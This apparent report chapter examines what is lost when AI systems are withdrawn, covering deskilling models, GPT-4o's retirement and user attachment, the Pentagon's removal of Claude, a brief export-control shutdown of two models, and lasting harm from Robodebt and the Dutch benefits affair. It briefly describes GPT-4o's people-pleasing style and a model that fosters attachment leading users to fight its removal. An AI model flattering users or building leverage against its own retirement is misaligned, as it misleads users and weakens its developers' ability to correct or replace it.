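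The data behind the forgetting rates are weak too. The colonoscopy rate, a loss of about 2% a week, comes from taking the Polish result at face value. If that loss continued for a year, doctors would lose about two-thirds of their ability to find adenomas unaided, yet the Japanese doctors showed no decline over three years. The aviation rate is calculated as if pilots had lost 38% of their ability, when the actual finding was that 38% of pilots failed a test.

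### Would recovery take centuries?

Park and colleagues write that a society which delegates for a decade "would require centuries of sustained AI-free practice to recover". We can check this by setting D to 0, which means that nobody uses AI any more, and solving the first equation. The time needed to get from no capability to half of full capability is:

t = [ln((0.5 + ε)/0.5) − ln ε] / [α(1 + ε)]

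With ε at 0.01, this is about 4.6/α, so the answer depends almost entirely on the learning rate and on what one unit of time means.

| Learning rate α | Where it comes from | Time from zero to half capability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 per unit | The simulations | 92 units: under two years if a unit is a week, nearly eight years if it is a month, 92 years if it is a year |
| 0.013, presumably per year | A fit to national mathematics scores | About 350 years |
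| About 0.5 per year | What children actually learn in ten years of school | About nine years |

The paper's supplement gives roughly 2,000 units for the first case, not 92. The larger figure is 1/(αε), which leaves out that people in the model learn faster as their skill returns. Elsewhere the paper gives 78 units for the same ε, which is much closer to what the equation implies.

Only the learning rate in the second row gives a result in centuries. Park and colleagues derived it by comparing the spread of the internet between 2003 and 2022 with scores in 15 countries on PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. The model fits those scores closely, but the rate describes how national averages drift, not how fast people learn. On the model's scale, the average 15-year-old in 2003 had a capability of about 0.64. A child starting from nothing and learning at 0.013 a year would need around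 400 years to reach that level, while real children took about ten. The third row uses the learning rate implied by those ten years.

The claim also depends on people losing nearly all their capability within a decade. At the forgetting rate from the same PISA data, 0.004 a year, people would lose only about 4% of their capability after ten years of complete delegation, and they would need about eight years to regain it. A recovery time of centuries requires combining fast forgetting from one kind of skill with slow learning from another.

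Skill can return about as quickly as it was lost. At Park and colleagues' baseline rates of learning (0.05) and forgetting (0.03), capability takes about 69 units of time to fall from 0.8 to 0.1 under complete delegation, and about 69 to climb back once the AI is gone. Recovery is slower if people forget faster than they learn. It may never start if the AI remains available, because people who are worse than the AI will keep delegating to it.

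The worry behind the model is still sensible. People relearn quickly when they have teachers, textbooks and colleagues who remember how to do the job. If a whole profession stops practising, those disappear too, and the ε in the equation gets smaller. That is a good reason for a hospital to schedule some work without AI so that some staff stay in practice, but it doesn't show that skills lost to AI are gone for centuries.

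### Skills that nobody misses

Many skills have disappeared without doing much harm. Few people can still calculate a square root by hand, for example. Teaching children every skill that machines have taken over would waste their time. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* notes that research on earlier technologies mostly counts against the fear of deskilling, and that people working with AI are often more capable than people without it.

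Park and colleagues test a version of this objection by giving people in their model two skills. When AI takes over one and people spend the time they save on the other, their total capability rises slightly, but the gain disappears once AI is good at both. This result only partly answers the objection, because the model assumes that only time and skill matter. A doctor who no longer has to search for adenomas might go home earlier, which also has value.

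Still, losing a skill does little harm if a substitute is always available. People can safely forget how to calculate square roots because calculators are cheap, many firms make them, and they won't all stop working on the same day. An AI tool that depends on one company's servers is a much less reliable substitute. The harm may also fall on someone other than the person who lost the skill. A doctor may be quite happy never to look for adenomas unaided again, but if the software stops, patients are harmed by the adenomas the doctor misses.

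### GPT-4o and its users

Some users lose a model they are attached to, rather than a skill. In August 2025, OpenAI removed its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT when it introduced GPT-5. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), GPT-4o was known for its people-pleasing style, and some users had become attached to it. After they protested, OpenAI brought it back for paying subscribers.

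On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said that newer models had become warmer and easier to customize, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. Business and educational customers could keep using it in custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Developers could still reach it through OpenAI's programming interface, so the model was still running.

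The 0.1% figure makes the loss look smaller than it was. ChatGPT has so many users that 0.1% of them is probably still hundreds of thousands of people. OpenAI had also restored GPT-4o only for paying subscribers, so if the percentage is of all users, it includes many people who couldn't have chosen the model. But the low figure does suggest that most users either didn't mind the change or got used to it.

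Researchers have mostly studied the people who objected to a withdrawal. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyzed 1,482 social media posts from the "#keep4o" protest. About 27% expressed an emotional bond with the model, 13% described relying on it for work or other practical purposes, and about a third did at least one of these. Some users had spent a long time learning the model's quirks and building their work around them, and one called losing it without notice "a huge blow to business".

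*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted a much larger set of about 57,000 posts by theme. Roughly 15% were about people's experiences with GPT-4o, and a similar share were about how OpenAI had behaved and whether users could trust it. Users also complained about the short notice and replacements that weren't ready. OpenAI could have prevented some of that anger by planning better, even if it had still retired the model.

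Some of the distress was about losing the model itself. *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who compared the old model to a friend and wrote, "I cried all morning." Such posts are good evidence that some people were very upset, but not of how many felt this way or for how long, since people who adapted had little reason to post.

A substitute may not help these users much, even if it is better by every technical measure. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) compares GPT-4o with its successors, which protesters called "cold" and "robotic", and concludes that empathy is not what changed. It interprets the protest as grief over a broken attachment rather than a reasoned judgment that the new models were worse. That may be true of many protesters, but it doesn't fit well with those who had built their work around GPT-4o.

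### Replika

An earlier case shows that a company can cause this kind of loss without withdrawing its product. Replika is an app that gives each user an AI companion. In February 2023 its maker, Luka, blocked erotic role play with the companions, and many users said their companion was no longer the same. In March, Luka restored the feature for people who had joined before the change.

In a 2024 working paper on the episode, *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI*, Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that users saw the change as a break in their companion's identity. This perception predicted both mourning and a lower opinion of the "new" companion. Users also reported feeling closer to their AI companion than to their best human friend. Because these findings concern what people felt and said, they are stronger evidence that users grieved than that they became ill.

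The Replika users still had the app and a companion with the same name, so by the definitions used for implants and recalls, Luka had only made a correction. Yet for some users, the correction removed what they were attached to. An update to a hosted model could do the same to people who notice that their companion seems different but never learn that the model has changed.

### Was the attachment itself harmful?

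Grief at losing a chatbot doesn't prove that having it was good for the user. Someone who quits smoking may feel terrible for weeks, even though quitting is good for them. A chatbot that agrees with everything could make a lonely person feel better while making it harder for them to deal with people who disagree with them. In that case, the distress comes from ending something harmful.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher who sees the attachment as a safety problem, because a model that responds well to people's feelings can lead them to oppose its removal. Even without any intent on the model's part, a company that trains its models partly on what users like may end up with one that users will fight to keep, whether or not it is good for them.

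On the other hand, some attached users may have been better off with GPT-4o. A person who is housebound, or who finds other people exhausting, may have no better company. Telling them the attachment was unhealthy, or taking away the chatbot, won't by itself give them friends. Rita Leggett's attachment to her brain implant was also intense, but few would call it harmful, since the device had helped her live with epilepsy.

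The posts can't show which description fits more users. To find out, researchers would have to measure people's loneliness, sleep and contact with others before a withdrawal and again some months later, and compare them with similar people who kept the model. The evidence that withdrawal caused short-term distress is fairly good, though only for the people who spoke up. The evidence that either the withdrawal or the attachment caused lasting harm is much weaker.

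If a company finds that a model is encouraging delusions in some of its users, it may have to withdraw the model without waiting for a long study. The users in most danger may be among those who protest hardest, and the August 2025 protest was enough to make OpenAI restore a model it had removed for ordinary commercial reasons. When OpenAI withdrew the model again, it gave two weeks' notice. Notice makes an ordinary retirement easier to bear, but in an emergency it would leave people exposed to the model for that long.

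## What institutions lose: two forced withdrawals of AI models in 2026

Most people who protested over GPT-4o had arranged only their own habits and work around it. An institution also has software that expects a model's answers in a certain form, security rules about which programs may run, and deadlines that assume the model's speed. In 2026 the US government twice forced users off AI models made by Anthropic, the developer of Claude. The Defense Department took seven months to remove Claude from its own systems. In June, Anthropic had to withdraw its two newest models, and it cut off all their users in one evening.

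### What the Pentagon used Claude for

In November 2024, Anthropic announced a partnership to bring Claude to US defense and intelligence agencies. Its partners were Amazon's cloud business and Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the military. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Claude was the first of the most advanced AI models to run on the government's classified networks. Anthropic received a $200 million defense contract in July 2025.

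Claude condensed long reports so analysts could read them faster and helped planners organize logistics data and find gaps in supply chains, according to TechRepublic's *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*. It was also part of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting.

In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, said the military used Claude more like a chatbot than an independent agent. It sat "on top" of existing software in a few tightly controlled places and couldn't send a command to a weapon. That should have made it fairly easy to remove, since no weapon would stop working without it.

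Fortune's *pentagon officially defines anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quoted the Defense Department's position that the military must be able to use technology "for all lawful purposes", without restrictions from a supplier. Anthropic refused to permit two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

### From the order to the end of use

On 27 February 2026, President Trump directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though the Defense Department and similar agencies would have six months to phase it out (Ma, 2026, *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic*). Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, promised "a seamless transition". He also announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms linked to foreign adversaries. Anthropic received the formal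 letter on 4 March, according to Janes. The designation also barred contractors from using Claude in their military work, so the withdrawal extended well beyond the Pentagon's own staff.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after Trump's order, so the phase-out took place during a war in which the military was using Claude. On 17 March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products used in those operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

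On 10 September, Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, told reporters that "about 90%" had moved off Anthropic's products and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, understood him to mean the military's classified systems. On 5 October, a Pentagon official said the Department had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to Genbeta's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), which draws on BBC reporting. That was 220 days after the order and about five weeks after Hegseth's end-of-August deadline. Genbeta notes that nobody has explained the delay.

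These dates provide little evidence that the last 10% was unusually hard to move. At a steady pace, a move that was 90% complete after 195 days would finish on day 217, close to when the Department said it had finished. But Michael's 90% was a spoken estimate, and he didn't say whether he was counting systems, users or tasks.

### What took seven months

Changing the model was quick, but most of the work involved everything people had attached to it. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it is "simple to swap out the models", and the magazine said this takes minutes on a classified network.

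**Recertification.** Software must pass a security review before it can run on a classified network. Joe Saunders, head of the government contractor RunSafe Security, said in March that certification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one, according to a Reuters report in Air Force Times. Lauren Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months".

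By Saunders's estimate, if the replacements had entered review on the day of Trump's order, they would have finished it between February and August 2027. The Department reported that it was done in October 2026. Some uses probably didn't need a full review, because the platform around the model already had approval. The Department also had a head start with suppliers, since Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the Grok models, had already agreed to the Pentagon's terms, and OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of the formal blacklisting. Even so, the Department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI in June, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

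Reviewers may also have worked faster because their superiors wanted the job finished. If so, they may have been as careful as usual or have let through problems that a longer review would have caught. A hospital or bank that has to satisfy an outside regulator probably couldn't count on such a quick review.

**Workflows in Maven.** Two people familiar with Maven told Reuters that it used multiple prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software. A workflow is a series of automated tasks. For example, one step might use the model to extract place names from a report, and the next might plot them on a map. Another model could return the names in a different format or leave out uncertain ones, and the map would be wrong even though each program was working as intended.

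One of the two sources therefore expected that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software as well as replace Claude. Developers elsewhere in the Pentagon had made their own agents (programs in which a model carries out several steps by itself) to sift through large amounts of data. They were frustrated that they would have to give these up too.

This work is hard to schedule because the people who wrote a prompt may not remember why they chose its wording. They adjusted it until Claude gave good answers. With a new model they have to repeat that trial and error, and somebody has to check the results against cases with known answers.

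**Learned habits.** Every model makes its own kinds of mistakes, and people who have used one for months know which answers to double-check. Lauren Kahn, who studies automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine too much), worried that staff would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the replacement made new ones. She expected "a slightly heightened risk" of automation bias early in the transition, and thought heavy users, who had built the most customized workflows, would be the most exposed.

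Her March warning was a prediction, so it isn't evidence that such errors happened. The loss she describes also differs from the deskilling that researchers looked for among colonoscopy doctors. Pentagon staff were losing their knowledge of one product's quirks, which they had learned in months, and they could presumably learn another product's quirks in about the same time.

A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to create workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to delay, betting that the government and Anthropic would reach an agreement before the deadline. Contractors were weighing whether to move quickly to a rival or to remove Claude in a way that would let them restore it later.

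A made-up example shows why waiting could be sensible. Suppose a team needs 20 weeks to rebuild its workflows, and its manager thinks there is a 40% chance of a settlement. If the team starts at once and a settlement then comes, the work is wasted, so the expected loss is eight weeks' work. With 26 weeks until the deadline, the team can wait six weeks for a settlement and still finish on time. But this leaves no slack, so the team will miss the deadline if rebuilding takes longer than 20 weeks.

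The signals were mixed enough to encourage this. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in early March that there had been "productive conversations" about continuing to use Claude or arranging a "smooth transition", according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). But Michael, who had led the talks for the Department, posted that they were over.

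Other parts of the military moved much faster. A Marine Corps colonel told Janes on 20 March that the Marines would not be using Claude in Maven. The Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to remove all Anthropic products by 1 September, sooner than the Pentagon required (TechNews, *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早*, 2026). One official said people were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this".

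The courts gave people who were waiting another reason to hope. On 27 August, six months after Trump's order, Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the blacklisting. But her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). On 25 September, in a parallel case, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one (*US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, Federal Times, 2026). Anthropic said it was considering asking the full court to review that decision. On 20 November, Morse still thought a rehearing was likely (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

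Even the judge who sided with Anthropic accepted that the Department could stop using the model. The first premise, that someone has the means and authority to stop a system, held well here, but the removal still wasn't quick. The delays came from the work that depended on Claude and from people who doubted the order would last. A regulator who withdraws a dangerous model could face the same doubt, since users who expect the model back in a month have little reason to rebuild what depended on it.

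### When did Maven stop using Claude?

Accounts differ on when the military stopped using Claude. Michael said on 10 September that all of the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". But Genbeta reports that Claude was still inside Maven more than a month after Hegseth's deadline, which would put it there at the start of October. Former defense officials and contractors, most of them anonymous, told the BBC that the military had used Claude for intelligence work and for operations against Iran until late September. *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese article that also relays the BBC, puts the last use in early October.

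Both sides could be partly right. Michael may have counted a task as moved once a replacement was handling it, while Claude stayed installed and some users kept going back to it. Different commands may also have switched at different times, as the Marines' early decision suggests. The June testing that Tech Times reported fits a summer switch but doesn't rule out a slower one.

Neither account comes from a neutral source. Michael was describing progress on his own department's order, in a dispute where he had publicly attacked Anthropic's executives. Some of the BBC's sources had left the Department and might not have known exactly what was running by September. Outsiders can't check what runs on a classified network, so a legislator who wanted to know whether the military had stopped using a model would have to rely on similar testimony, unless someone with clearance inspected the logs.

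### What the Department lost

The clearest losses came in the first weeks. One official told Reuters in March that staff were in some cases using tools such as Microsoft Excel to do work by hand that Claude had done, including searching large data sets. Developers had lost Claude Code, which several people said the Pentagon used widely. An IT contractor called Claude "the best" and complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. The contractor also said the Department's career IT staff hated the move because they "had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI".

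These complaints come from people who had just lost a tool they liked, and some of the contractors had a commercial interest in avoiding the change. The complaints still show that the loss was real at the time. According to 吳, a former official told the BBC that these systems aren't "plug and play" and that removing an integrated one would be painful.

By September the official view was very different. Michael said that the transition had "been great", that Maven users who had seen the newer versions of ChatGPT liked them "a lot better than Anthropic", and that they found Grok much faster than both. In October, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said the change had not hampered operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*).

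Both men had reasons to present the change as a success. Michael had pushed for it, and Palantir sells the platform that had to keep working. Neither supported his comment with a survey, an error rate or a count of hours. The claim could still be true, because AI models improve quickly and Michael was comparing Claude with newer versions of ChatGPT. If the military's copy of Claude had received no updates since the spring, a rival's latest model could easily have been better by September. Users would then have preferred the replacement mainly because it was more recent, and they might have liked a newer Claude just as much.

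The disagreement between March and September may therefore be smaller than it looks. People lost time and working tools during the changeover, and some of them then got models they preferred. The later gain doesn't cancel the loss, especially during a war, but it means the loss was probably temporary for many users.

A better-known comparison is weaker evidence about Claude than it appears. One US official told Vincent in September that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. The official was talking about GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for using AI on unclassified work. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the portal offered Google's Gemini at first and added Grok and ChatGPT on 31 August. The official blamed the portal's restrictions. It couldn't run agents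 or read an inbox, and other programs couldn't connect to it. Most of the gap would presumably have remained if Claude had been under the same restrictions.

Anthropic also had losses, and says the supply-chain designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. If that figure is right, most of the loss came from the designation rather than from the Pentagon's own decision to stop using Claude, since losing the $200 million contract would have cost far less. An institution that only wants to stop using a product can do so without imposing a cost on this scale.

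### Nineteen days without Fable and Mythos

Judge Gregory Katsas upheld the designation, citing Hegseth's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. By then, a government order had already unexpectedly shut down two of Anthropic's models for the general public.

Mythos 5 has powerful cybersecurity abilities, and Anthropic had offered it only to selected organisations. Fable 5 has the same underlying abilities, with added safeguards that make it suitable for general release. Jeremy Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the Commerce Department used export controls to forbid Anthropic from giving either model to any foreign national. Officials told the company that they had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and could draw similar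 abilities out of other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

The order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, and Anthropic disabled both models late that evening. Customers had a few hours' notice at most, and those who learned of the shutdown from Anthropic's announcement had none. The government had allowed six months for the Defense Department's withdrawal.

The shutdown also cut off Americans, although the order applied only to foreigners. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company said it had no choice but to cut off everyone. It probably had no quick way to establish each user's nationality. Approving a list of organisations is easier, and the first partial exception took that form. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that over 100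 US companies and federal agencies regained access to Mythos about a week before the shutdown ended.

On 30 June, Anthropic announced that the government had relaxed the controls, and by 1 July users worldwide had access to Fable again after 19 days without it. The company agreed to let federal authorities test future models before release.

Anthropic's other models kept running, including Claude Opus 4.8, its most recent model below the two it had withdrawn, so most customers could switch to an older model without signing a new contract. Customers who had chosen Fable for tasks that Opus couldn't do well had a harder time, and so did anyone in the middle of such a task on Friday evening.

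How much work the shutdown disrupted is unclear. Anthropic apologized and described Fable as a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but that figure counts everyone who could have used the model and doesn't show how many noticed the shutdown, how many switched to Opus, or how much time they lost. Neither of Fortune's two reports on the episode estimates the damage. It was probably modest for most people, because the shutdown began at the start of a weekend and the models were Anthropic's newest, so few institutions had spent long arranging their procedures around them. But a company that had just built a product on Fable could have lost a great deal in 19 days.

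Michael Vermeer of RAND thought a worldwide AI cut-off almost impossible, but it took an evening for these two models, which ran on servers under one company's control. Anthropic could act that quickly because it left its customers to rebuild their own workflows afterwards. The Pentagon had to rebuild its own workflows too, but it kept using Claude while it did so. If Anthropic had cut the military off on 27 February, that would also have taken an evening, but the Pentagon would still have faced months of recertification and rebuilding, with a war starting the next day. The six months' notice let the Department spread out that work.

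Waiting also turned out to be the better choice in June. A customer that began moving its software to a rival on 13 June might have finished just as Fable came back, and would have been better off using Opus for those three weeks. But nobody knew on 13 June how long the withdrawal would last, so the outcome is a poor guide to the next one.

### Substitution is not reversion

People went on using AI after both withdrawals. The Pentagon moved from Claude to models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, and Fable's users could switch to Opus or a competitor's model. Both cases were substitutions, as defined at the start. They provide a good deal of evidence about how long an institution takes to change models, but very little about whether it could work without one.

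For many purposes, an institution needs only a substitute. The Pentagon's dispute was over a supplier's terms of use, and switching to a supplier with different terms could resolve it. Michael concluded that the Department had been wrong to rely on a single model, so he favored having several.

Changing suppliers doesn't help when the problem comes from using AI at all, or from a weakness that all the leading models share. If the military found that analysts who read AI summaries miss details they would have caught in the full reports, replacing Claude with ChatGPT wouldn't fix the problem. Anthropic defended Fable by claiming that the method for getting around the model's safeguards would produce similar results with GPT-5.5. If that was true, customers who switched to GPT-5.5 moved to a model with a similar weakness.

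The only reported return to older tools in either case is the official's account of staff going back to Excel. It shows that some people could still do the work, at least for a while, but they were unusually well placed to do so. Anthropic announced Claude's arrival on classified networks in November 2024, so when Trump gave his order, even the earliest users had relied on it there for only about 15 months. Their old tools were still on their computers, and most of them had presumably done the same job before Claude arrived. An agency that had used AI for ten years might have few people left who remembered how to work without it.

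Trump's order gave most civilian agencies no phase-out, so some of their staff may have had to work without AI until a replacement arrived. How they coped would be better evidence about reversion than what happened at the Pentagon.

An institution may have too few staff to work without AI, even if they have kept all their skills. If work without AI took 12 times as long, the ratio in the official's comparison of home and office, a team of five would need 60 people to keep up. That ratio is only a rough guide, because both settings had AI of some kind. The team couldn't hire 55 more people in a week, so it would have to decide which questions to stop answering. Excel users at the Pentagon may have faced a milder version of this choice, since searching by hand leaves time for fewer searches.

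Meanwhile, parts of the Department were making reversion harder. In September, another official told Vincent about an edict that nobody could bring work into the office without having run it through AI at least once. The edict was meant to force staff to learn a new skill, which is reasonable if the Department expects to have AI from now on. But a team that follows this rule for several years gets no practice at finishing work without AI, whichever company supplies the model.

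## What remains after an AI system is switched off

When the Pentagon replaced Claude, the summaries that Claude had written for analysts presumably stayed in the files, along with whatever the analysts had concluded from them. Leftovers like these are the main reason to doubt the second premise, that stopping a system ends its effects. This residue comes in four kinds. The hospital that gave up its scan-reading tool could have all of them:

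- Altered records and labels: the tool's findings are still in the patient files, perhaps with nothing to show that a program wrote them.
- Routines that persist: staff still sort scans into the urgency categories that came with the tool.
- Decisions already taken about people: a patient who had an unnecessary operation after a false alarm can't undo it.
- Copies beyond recall: if the developer let anyone download the tool, other people can go on running it.

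(Implants can also leave hardware in the body, and the workflows that Pentagon staff built for Claude in Maven are routines of this sort.)

### Contaminated records and leftover routines

Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, argues that the rules for governing AI concentrate on systems in use and treat withdrawal as a technical shutdown. Frimpong's "debris" is close to residue and has six types: altered data, persistent workflows, lasting harm to people the system treated wrongly, deskilling, lost trust in the institution, and a clean-up that nobody accepts responsibility for. The last two could follow any scandal, with or without AI. The list doesn't include copies, because Frimpong is writing about the institution that withdraws a system.

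Data becomes contaminated when an institution files a system's output as if it were a fact. For example, a program gives someone a high risk score, a clerk saves it, and the next official to open the file assumes the person is high-risk. The score can influence decisions long after the program is switched off. If the institution later trains another model on its files, the new model may learn the old one's mistakes.

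Routines persist because people have organized their work around the system's categories and thresholds, which survive as informal "best practice". Frimpong suggests finding these routines by comparing written procedures from before and after the system was withdrawn, and checking whether any step still assumes the system's output exists.

One of Frimpong's two cases is a recruiting tool that Amazon developed between 2014 and 2017. It gave job applicants one to five stars, based on a decade of the company's hiring decisions. Most of the people hired had been men, and the tool learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's" and graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon dropped the project when it couldn't reliably correct this.

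The case shows that old records can pass a bias on to a new system. As Frimpong notes, it doesn't show that the tool left any bias behind at Amazon, because nobody has published an account of how the company hired people afterwards. Recruiters reportedly looked at the ratings but didn't rely on them alone, so any lasting effect may have been small.

### Robodebt

Much better evidence comes from Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering overpaid welfare benefits. It was a rule-based system that did little more than division. Benefits depend on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office assesses income by the year, so the scheme divided the annual figure evenly across the fortnights.

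Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the half of the year when she had a job, and correctly reported no income for the 13 fortnights when she claimed benefits. Averaging her earnings over the whole year gave A$1,000 a fortnight, so she seemed to have hidden income. Unless she could explain the difference, the government decided that she owed it money.

The Australian government had no proper legal basis for Robodebt. Between July 2015 and November 2019, it unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to Beach (2026), the judge in the resulting class action, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*.

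On 19 November 2019 the Australian government announced that it would stop raising debts from averaged income alone. But the welfare agency, Services Australia, kept collecting each existing debt until staff had established that it came from averaging. *Services Australia's Income Compliance Program*, a report by the Commonwealth Ombudsman (Manthorpe, 2021), found that staff had to check every debt by hand because the agency's records did not mark which debts came from averaging.

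The agency said it couldn't freeze all the suspect debts at once, because its software divided each person's repayments among everything they owed. Manthorpe thought it should have paused them all anyway. Some people couldn't get an advance on their benefits because an unlawful debt was still on their record. By September 2020 the agency had identified 5,833 people who had continued to pay off averaged debts through arrangements such as direct debits, which only they could cancel. A tribunal had upheld some debts using averaged income, and in April 2021 the agency still hadn't decided how to handle them.

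| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2015 | Robodebt begins |
| November 2019 | The agency stops raising debts from averaged income alone |
| May 2020 | Staff have checked most of the debts, and the government promises refunds |
| July–November 2020 | The agency pays most of the refunds |
| June 2021 | A court approves a first settlement of about A$112 million |
| July 2023 | A Royal Commission, a formal public inquiry, publishes its report |
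| June 2026 | The court approves a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million |
| February 2027 | Expected end of fixed payments of A$1,000 or A$1,750 |
| July 2028 | Expected end of payments for individually assessed claims |

The last two dates are Beach's estimates, based on the evidence. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* gives an earlier date, the end of 2026, but that seems unlikely because somebody has to assess each claim individually. If Beach's estimate is right, repayment and compensation will have taken eight years and eight months, twice as long as the scheme ran.

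Some people never got their money back. About 3,300 people entitled to refunds had died, and the agency was still looking for around 14,600 others, according to Stawell Times' *Centrelink chases thousands to repay debts*. Services Australia's *Robodebt refunds* reports that a very small number of former customers were still owed refunds in January 2025.

Robodebt has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The unlawful debts and the two settlements add up to almost exactly that amount, so most of that cost seems to be money the government was never owed.

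Refunds couldn't undo the harm people had already suffered. Some went without food or fell deep into debt, and some killed themselves. The second settlement covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt had contributed to that death. Beach called the suffering "immeasurable and ongoing" and said no amount of money could be adequate.

Robodebt would hardly count as AI today, but its lasting effects came from decisions that officials had acted on, and officials could act on a language model's output in the same way. Those decisions might be even harder to correct. Robodebt's income averaging left an obvious pattern, the same income every fortnight, which staff used to decide which debts to check first. If a clerk reads a model's summary before refusing a claim, the file may contain no such pattern.

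### The Dutch benefits affair

Frimpong's other case is the Dutch childcare benefits affair. From 2013 to 2019 the tax authority used a statistical system to flag possibly fraudulent claims. The system learned from data, unlike Robodebt, but it was a simple risk classifier compared with a language model. It treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. A parliamentary inquiry concluded that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021. Frimpong also cites Amnesty International's finding that, as an indirect result of the affair, youth-protection services took children from their homes in more than 1,600 cases.

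The clean-up has lasted longer than the system did. More than 69,000 parents applied for compensation, and officials finished assessing their applications only at the end of 2025, according to a document from the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament. Parents recognized as victims received at least €30,000 each. The budget is approaching €12 billion and thousands of objections remain open, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*.

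The government hopes to finish by the end of 2027. In September 2026, however, a foundation that handles claims for additional damage was completing about 300 a month and needed to complete at least 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). Those figures imply a backlog of roughly 10,000 claims, which would take until well into 2029 to clear at that pace.

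The newspaper NRC found that the finance ministry had also wrongly recognized at least 20,000 parents as victims under the compensation scheme, which delayed help for actual victims (Hart van Nederland, *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen*, 2026). More people may still become entitled to compensation. In November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent, according to the members of parliament van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (*Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026).

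### A protocol for withdrawal

Frimpong proposes a "decommissioning protocol" for institutions that withdraw an AI system. It has 13 steps, numbered from zero, and each requires documents that an auditor could inspect:

- Step 0: Define what triggers a withdrawal, and have someone sign the decision.
- Step 1: Freeze the "decision footprint" by saving the system's outputs, the decision logs and copies of the data.
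- Step 2: Record what the system was meant to do and what people actually used it for.
- Step 3: Review incidents and near misses.
- Step 4: Check whether the system altered data, labels or categories that remain in use.
- Step 5: Compare procedures from before and after the AI to find routines that have outlasted it.
- Step 6: Assess whether staff can still do the work themselves.
- Step 7: Use complaints and feedback to look for lasting exclusion and loss of trust.
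- Step 8: Give people a way to challenge past decisions and seek correction or compensation.
- Step 9: Name an officer who is responsible for the remaining risks.
- Step 10: Make the repairs, such as correcting data, retraining staff and rewriting procedures.
- Step 11: Tell the public what failed and what has changed.
- Step 12: Archive the lessons and apply them to future purchases and audits.

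The list is sensible, but Robodebt suggests two changes. Step 1 has to start on the day the system does, because logs saved at withdrawal won't contain important facts that nobody recorded while it was running. The protocol also lacks an explicit step for suspending the system's past decisions while somebody reviews them, which was the most urgent need for people still paying off unlawful debts in 2020.

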